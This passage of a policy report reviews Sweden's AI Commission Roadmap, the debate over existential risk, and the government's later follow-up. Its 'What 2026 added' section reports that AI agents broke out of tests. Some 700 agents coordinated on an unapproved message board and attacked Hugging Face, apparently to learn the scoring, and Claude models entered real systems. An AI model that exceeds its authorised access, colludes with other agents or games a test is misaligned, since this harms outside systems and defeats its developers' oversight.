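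The Commission wrote that concerns about existential risk "need to be taken into account", but regretted that parts of the public discussion had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability" (*mycket låg sannolikhet* in the Swedish text). Neither version gives a source for the probability, a figure, or a period of time. The only footnote in the passage refers to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which is hardly evidence that the risk is low. In the next sentence the Commission required work on AI risks to be evidence-based, a requirement its own claim about probability doesn't meet.

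Some evidence was available in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey is weak evidence about the risk itself, and even Häggström (2024), who takes the risk very seriously, warned that the answers were inconsistent and varied with the framing of the questions. But it does show that researchers were far from agreed that the risk was "very low", and a committee that asked for evidence could at least have cited the survey and explained what was wrong with it.

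The Commission was willing to act without complete knowledge to gain the benefits of AI, but asked for firmer evidence about the largest risk. In its defence, nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened, and those who want to stop a useful technology should have to give strong reasons. The Commission also proposed an institute that could have studied the risk.

Even a low probability might not settle the matter. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagined a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The comparison is a little unfair, because people could lose far more than five minutes from slower AI development if the technology improves health care as much as the Commission hoped. But it does show that people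 need to know how low a "very low" risk is, and what they would get in return, before they can decide whether to accept it.

### A Swedish quarrel

Swedes were arguing about the risks of AI well before the Commission existed. In late March 2023 Häggström told GU Journal, the University of Gothenburg's magazine, that he had signed the pause letter without hesitation. He added that a pause was not enough, and that the aim was to get the right people to stop and let legislation catch up. Soon afterwards Max Tegmark, a Swedish-born physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, claimed that half of all AI researchers put the risk of humanity's downfall at about 10 per cent. That is near the upper end of what Grace and colleagues later found.

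Mathias Sundin, an editor-in-chief and member of the Commission, took the other side. In an article in the online magazine *Quillette*, he portrayed Tegmark as a doomsayer and quoted a Swedish radio talk in which Tegmark said that AI would "probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Häggström (2024), in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, accepted that the quotation was authentic but disputed how Sundin had used it. The exchange took place in March 2024, while the Commission was at work. The Commission's later complaint about the public debate is similar in spirit to Sundin's article, though the text doesn't show who wrote the complaint.

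In his lecture in Lund in May 2025, half a year after the Roadmap, Häggström did not mention the Commission but contradicted it on almost every point. He called for an emergency brake on the most powerful systems so that research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) could catch up. He said nobody had a convincing plan for solving alignment. He conceded that the race between companies, and between the United States and China, would make braking difficult.

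Häggström's main evidence that time was short came from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures how long a task takes a human expert and then tests whether AI can do it. The length of task AI could complete had risen from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in early 2025, doubling every seven months. At that pace it would reach about eight hours by December 2026. The trend has held up, and the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also relied on the more speculative *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI matches the best AI developers during 2027 and, a few months later, far surpasses people at everything that matters. In one of its two endings, humanity is extinct by 2030. He stressed that the uncertainty was great and gave no probability of his own.

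Häggström also said in Lund that the future is not carved in stone, which is close to the Commission's "not fated". The Commission concluded from this that Sweden should hurry, while Häggström concluded that the world should slow down. He has not changed his mind, and in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026) he called AI the greatest single risk factor for the rest of the 2020s.

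### What 2026 added

During 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems while their developers were testing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) examined a case in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real systems. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at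 concealment. These incidents show that AI systems can pursue a goal by harmful means that nobody asked for, that they can cooperate in doing so, and that test environments don't always contain them, so that part of the argument can no longer fairly be called "speculative". The incidents do not show systems that sought to survive or that people could not stop, and they provide very little evidence about how likely extinction is. The Commission may still be right about the probability, but it would now need to explain why.

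Sweden does not appear to have founded the Institute for AI Security by December 2026. The government has instead acted on cybersecurity through the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA), the signals intelligence agency that would have had a seat on the institute's expert council. On 1 July 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of FRA, took over the civil defence authority's cyber work. According to CERT-SE's *Nu samlas cyberverksamheten hos Nationellt cybersäkerhetscenter* (2026), this included the national IT incident team and the coordination centre for cybersecurity research.

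Two AI assignments followed. On 9 July, Regeringen (2026), the Swedish government, announced that the centre would coordinate and strengthen work on cybersecurity linked to the development of new AI models. The formal assignment, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), makes it responsible for national coordination. On 2 September, the government announced plans to use AI for cyber defence in Regeringen's *Sveriges cybersäkerhet ska stärkas med AI* (2026). Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten att analysera och påbörja utvecklingen* (2026), issued on 4 September, requires FRA and the Armed Forces to analyse what an AI-supported national cybersecurity capability would need and to begin developing it.

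The two assignments fit the Commission's view that AI both threatens computer systems and can help protect them. They are not a substitute for the institute, which would have worked independently, studied all kinds of AI risk and published its conclusions each year.

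## How was it received, and what did the government do with it?

AI organisations and the tech industry welcomed the Roadmap and told the government to hurry. Martin Svensson, head of AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, called it "an important stepping stone" in the centre's *The Swedish Government's AI Commission submits its final report* (2024) and asked for substantial investment in several sectors. Svensson had been a member of the Commission, so his approval is weak evidence of what outsiders thought.

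In *AI Commission raises the bar for government*, two policy experts at TechSverige, a trade and employers' organisation with about 1,400 member companies, urged the government to make the Roadmap its strategy. They wanted the government to start at once, without waiting for the digitalisation strategy that the responsible minister, Erik Slottner, was preparing.

They also complained that the telecoms chapter proposed little beyond studies, and that universities would get billions while the Commission set aside nothing to make public data free of charge, which would cost a fraction as much. They wrote that Sweden's strength would lie in applying AI. The Commission had argued the same, yet research took more than a quarter of its five-year budget. But many of the new doctoral students and combined positions would bring AI into other subjects and workplaces.

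TechSverige also wanted the Commission to use the seven months left of its mandate. In *The AI Commission should use the time and continue its work*, it asked the government to extend the mandate so that the Commission could propose which public data to make free, write a strategy for AI in primary schools, and work out in detail how the team of experts for the public sector would operate. The first two tasks would have filled gaps in the Roadmap, but the government did not take up the idea.

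### Too slow for industry, too quick for Gothenburg

The Ministry of Finance sent the Roadmap out for consultation on 4 March 2025, with responses due by 4 June. TechSverige complained in *The government has received the roadmap and consultation responses*, published that June, that the consultation had in many cases only delayed the work. Many of the proposals are for an inquiry or an assignment to an agency, and the results often have to go out for comment again.

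According to Göteborgs Stad's *Remiss från Finansdepartementet* (2025), Gothenburg's city executive office had too little time to let the city's political committees respond, so it asked twelve municipal departments and companies instead.

TechSverige was right that a proposal to start an inquiry hardly needs three months of comment. But the government had budgeted for some measures before June. Gothenburg's officials noted in May, before the consultation closed, that the spring budget contained money for the AI Workshop, the regulatory sandbox, media literacy and the training of Swedish language models. TechSverige thought that budget contained no major AI measures.

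TechSverige's *Remissvar avseende betänkandet Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025) went through all 75 proposals and rejected only two. One was to improve statistics on data centres, which new rules would soon provide. The other was that essential services should consider digital sovereignty when deciding how to use AI, which TechSverige thought was probably disproportionate.

In November it had wanted the Roadmap to become the government's strategy, but by June it thought the Roadmap could hardly count as a proper strategy because many proposals were undeveloped. It did think a formal strategy would be useful to cite in surveys of which countries have one. The point was cynical but also practical, since government strategy was Sweden's weakest area in the Global AI Index.

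### Who should build it, and where?

TechSverige did not oppose the AI Workshop, but it wanted private suppliers to come first. It worried that the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency would act like companies in the market instead of customers. The Commission's main argument was that hundreds of public bodies should not each build the same service. That is a good reason to share services, but not necessarily for the state to build them, since a catalogue of purchased products could save much of the same work. The need to protect sensitive data is a better reason for the state to run the platform itself.

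The free tools in "AI for all" were received more sceptically. TechSverige agreed that everyone should be able to learn about AI, but found it "somewhat odd" for the state to vet AI services and warned that free access could harm competition and innovation. The Commission wanted to narrow the gap between young and old users, but the leading chatbots already had free versions, so price was probably not what kept most pensioners away.

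TechSverige supported the proposed inquiry into reversing the main rule in secrecy law, but would have given priority to another of the Commission's proposals, modernising the separate statutes that govern particular public registers. These statutes often decide what an agency may do with its data, whatever the Secrecy Act allows. Gothenburg also welcomed a review of secrecy law. Its IT department asked for clear guidance on interpreting the rules, especially for sensitive personal data. A municipality would need this guidance whether or not the main rule was reversed.

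Örebro University's main objection, in its *Remissvar över betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), was that AI expertise exists all over Sweden and the new initiatives should not all end up in the big cities. It wanted the graduate school spread over several towns and universities, and local nodes to complement the cybersecurity centre in Stockholm. A small research budget does go further in a few places than in many, which supports the Commission's centres of excellence, and Örebro, as a regional university, had an interest in the outcome. But many of the municipalities that most need help with AI are far from Stockholm.

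Örebro also wanted the state to expand WASP, the Wallenberg-funded research programme, instead of creating parallel structures. The Commission's research package was about as large as WASP, so duplication was a real risk. The AI Hub carried the same risk, because AI Competence for Sweden, a university network the government launched in 2018, already ran a website listing AI courses for working people.

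Örebro thought that too few of the proposals, 13 of 75, concerned skills. It argued that companies invest less in training than is good for society, and that the tax system makes this worse by favouring machines and research over staff courses. TechSverige also wanted a tax deduction for AI training. The Commission had mostly relied on universities and other educators to offer courses, which does little to get employers to give staff time to attend.

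Örebro University's criticism of the Commission's view of the future was harder to answer. The university called the labour market analysis insufficient and asked for scenarios, because AI might change work faster than earlier technologies had. It also said that ignoring what other countries would do could weaken the credibility of the Commission's forecasts.

Gothenburg's officials were positive about the Roadmap overall but could not work out what the proposals would cost municipalities, because the Commission had mainly estimated the cost to the state. They wanted to know how much funding, training and legal help to expect. They also regretted that the government had kept schools out of the Commission's remit, and that the impact assessment did not consider how the proposals would affect children.

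### About a fifth of the money

The largest sums came in the 2026 budget. According to TechSverige's *A workshop, a factory and a bigger sandbox* (2025), the budget gave AI and data SEK 479 million for that year and an estimated SEK 500 million a year from 2027 to 2030. That makes about SEK 2.5 billion over five years, compared with the SEK 11.5 billion the Commission had asked for. The AI Workshop alone was supposed to receive SEK 500 million in its second year, more than the whole AI and data package for 2026.

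The comparison somewhat understates the government's spending on AI, because it also funded AI through other channels. The innovation agency Vinnova, for example, was to spend at least SEK 570 million in 2026 on a programme for advanced digitalisation that includes AI in industry. Even so, the government chose a much smaller programme than the full one the Commission had described. In *Government's AI investments mark a first step* (2025), AI Sweden welcomed the funding for several of the Commission's proposals and considered the AI Workshop particularly significant.

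Other measures cost little. According to TechSverige's *Over a hundred AI gifts before Christmas* (2025), the government told more than a hundred authorities to report on how they could make better use of AI and data. The Commission had wanted clearer reporting of this kind. TechSverige also supported it, but had warned in its consultation response that too much reporting could be counterproductive.

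### A strategy, nearly a year late

The Commission wanted a national AI strategy in spring 2025, and the government adopted one in February 2026. The Ministry of Finance's *Sweden's AI Strategy in five minutes* (2026) called it the first Swedish strategy to take a comprehensive approach to AI. The Government Offices' Swedish text, *Sveriges AI-strategi*, names the Roadmap and the digitalisation strategy as its basis. The strategy aims to make Sweden one of the world's ten leading AI nations.

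*Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) had a much brighter tone than the Commission's roadmap. In its foreword, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Slottner wrote that Sweden is "in many ways a leader in the digital economy". AI Sweden (2026) welcomed the strategy's clear goals but said that meeting them would require courageous leadership and a lot of money.

At the launch, Kristersson also announced a Swedish-language AI model (The Star, *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish*, 2026). Instead of appointing the coordinator the Commission had proposed, the government asked the National Library to report by 1 June 2026 on how the public sector could use the library's own models, including the costs and copyright questions.

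Regeringskansliet's *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, the action plan attached to the strategy, gives the details. The government had decided on most of the plan's measures in 2025 and wrote that they dealt with "large parts" of the Commission's proposals. The plan has something on nearly every area in the Roadmap, but the government's description is less fair on substance. The plan has no task force, AI Hub or free AI tools, and some of its measures are only intentions, such as a policy on cloud services and talks with unions and employers about AI at work.

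The plan also contains measures the Commission never proposed, including a law that would let the police use AI for real-time facial recognition in public places.

By early December 2026, ten of the main proposals stood as follows. "Not taken up" means that the action plan contains no such measure.

| Proposal | What the Commission asked for | What the government decided | Date | Money decided | Status |
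|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | Adoption in spring 2025 | Strategy with an action plan | February 2026 | No separate sum | Carried out, late |
| AI Factory | €30 million, then €10 million a year for four years | Funding for part of the Swedish share of Mimer, in Linköping | 2026 budget | Part of the SEK 479 million for 2026 | Carried out |
| AI Workshop | SEK 2,145 million over five years | Assignment and funding to the two agencies | From 2025 | Part of the SEK 479 million for 2026 | Partly carried out |
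| Research package | SEK 655 million a year | Excellence clusters and AI graduate schools | 2025 | At least SEK 100 million a year for AI | Partly carried out |
| Regulatory sandbox and advice | SEK 16 million a year, for companies and public bodies | Larger grant to the privacy authority, aimed at public bodies | From 2025 | Part of the SEK 479 million for 2026 | Partly carried out |
| Clearer rules on cloud services | A broader rule for public bodies | Inquiry into public access, AI and cloud services | September 2026 | None | Under inquiry |
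| Reversal of the secrecy rule | An inquiry | An inquiry into techniques that protect privacy, but none into reversal | 2025 | None | Not taken up |
| Task force | SEK 35 million a year for five years | None | – | None | Not taken up |
| "AI for all" | Free access to vetted AI tools, no price given | None | – | None | Not taken up |
| AI Hub | SEK 10 million a year | None | – | None | Not taken up |

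The government mostly accepted proposals that an existing agency could carry out and left aside those that would have changed how Sweden is governed. The clearest example of a proposal it left aside is the task force, which TechSverige had supported on the grounds that earlier digital strategies had little effect on policy.

In September 2026, shortly before the election, the government appointed the inquiry into cloud services. According to Regeringskansliet's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026), the inquiry will analyse the legal conditions for using AI and external cloud services. The document's title refers to the Swedish principle that the public may see official documents, which the Commission's cloud proposal had not focused on. Because the inquiry was appointed almost two years after the Roadmap, any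 change in the law is still some way off.

The government's skills programme was also smaller than the Commission's. The government paid seven universities to develop short AI courses for working people in 2025 and made the funding permanent in 2026. It asked universities to report on how they bring AI into their degree programmes, but the action plan includes nothing comparable to the SEK 750 million that the Commission wanted for training university teachers. The closest measure to "AI for all" is a planned assignment for the Post and Telecom Authority to promote safe use of digital services, with a focus on AI.

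### What would have happened anyway?

The AI Workshop is the strongest evidence of the Roadmap's influence. The government assigned it to the two agencies the Commission had specified and kept the Commission's name for it. The Ministry of Finance's file on the assignment is number 18 for 2025, so the ministry probably opened it within weeks of receiving the Roadmap.

The Commission had less influence on the AI Factory, since it had only asked the state to co-finance an existing EU programme. Sweden had already won the EU money when TechSverige responded to the consultation in June 2025. The Roadmap may still have made it easier to budget for Sweden's share.

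Much of the research money comes from the government's research bill, which Swedish governments present every four years. The plan to prepare for at least 300 TWh of electricity demand in 2045 comes from an energy bill of the 2023/24 parliamentary session. The privacy authority's sandbox and the national media literacy programme also predate the Commission's report, and the government extended them.

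EU law required another measure in the plan. In 2024 the government had appointed an inquiry into how to adapt Swedish law to the EU AI Act. The inquiry delivered its proposals as SOU 2025:101, and the consultation on them ended on 23 February 2026. The Commission wanted a sandbox and advice that met the Act's requirements, but Sweden would have needed national rules even without the Roadmap.

By 2026 the government had also taken up projects the Commission had not proposed. In July it gave the Tax Agency a task connected with AI gigafactories, very large European computing centres for AI. Regeringskansliet's *Sverige och EU tar första steg mot AI-gigafabriker* (2026) listed among the reasons greater independence, which had mattered less to the Commission. In October the government authorised the agency to enter a joint procurement agreement with the EU's supercomputing body (Regeringskansliet,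 *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker*, 2026).

### A minister for AI

Kristersson remained prime minister after the September 2026 election but did not present his new government until 4 December (Regeringskansliet, *Sveriges nya regering*, 2026). Responsibility for AI moved from the Ministry of Finance, where Slottner had handled digital policy, to the new business minister, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist. She is also deputy prime minister (Regeringskansliet, *Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist*, 2026).

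Cavling (2026) reported in *Nya näringsministern* that the new business minister called AI the government's most important issue, on a par with cutting emissions. She said AI must influence everything the government does and that ensuring this would be her job. Her role resembles the one the Commission had in mind for the task force. As deputy prime minister, she has more political weight than a state secretary, but she will work from a single ministry and is also responsible for business and space policy.

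She announced no new money for AI on her first day. The government must first persuade the Sweden Democrats, who are not part of it, to support its amending budget. It also inherits a strategy that is less than a year old. TechSverige warned in 2025 that governments seldom do much with their predecessors' strategies, though this government has the same prime minister as the last one.
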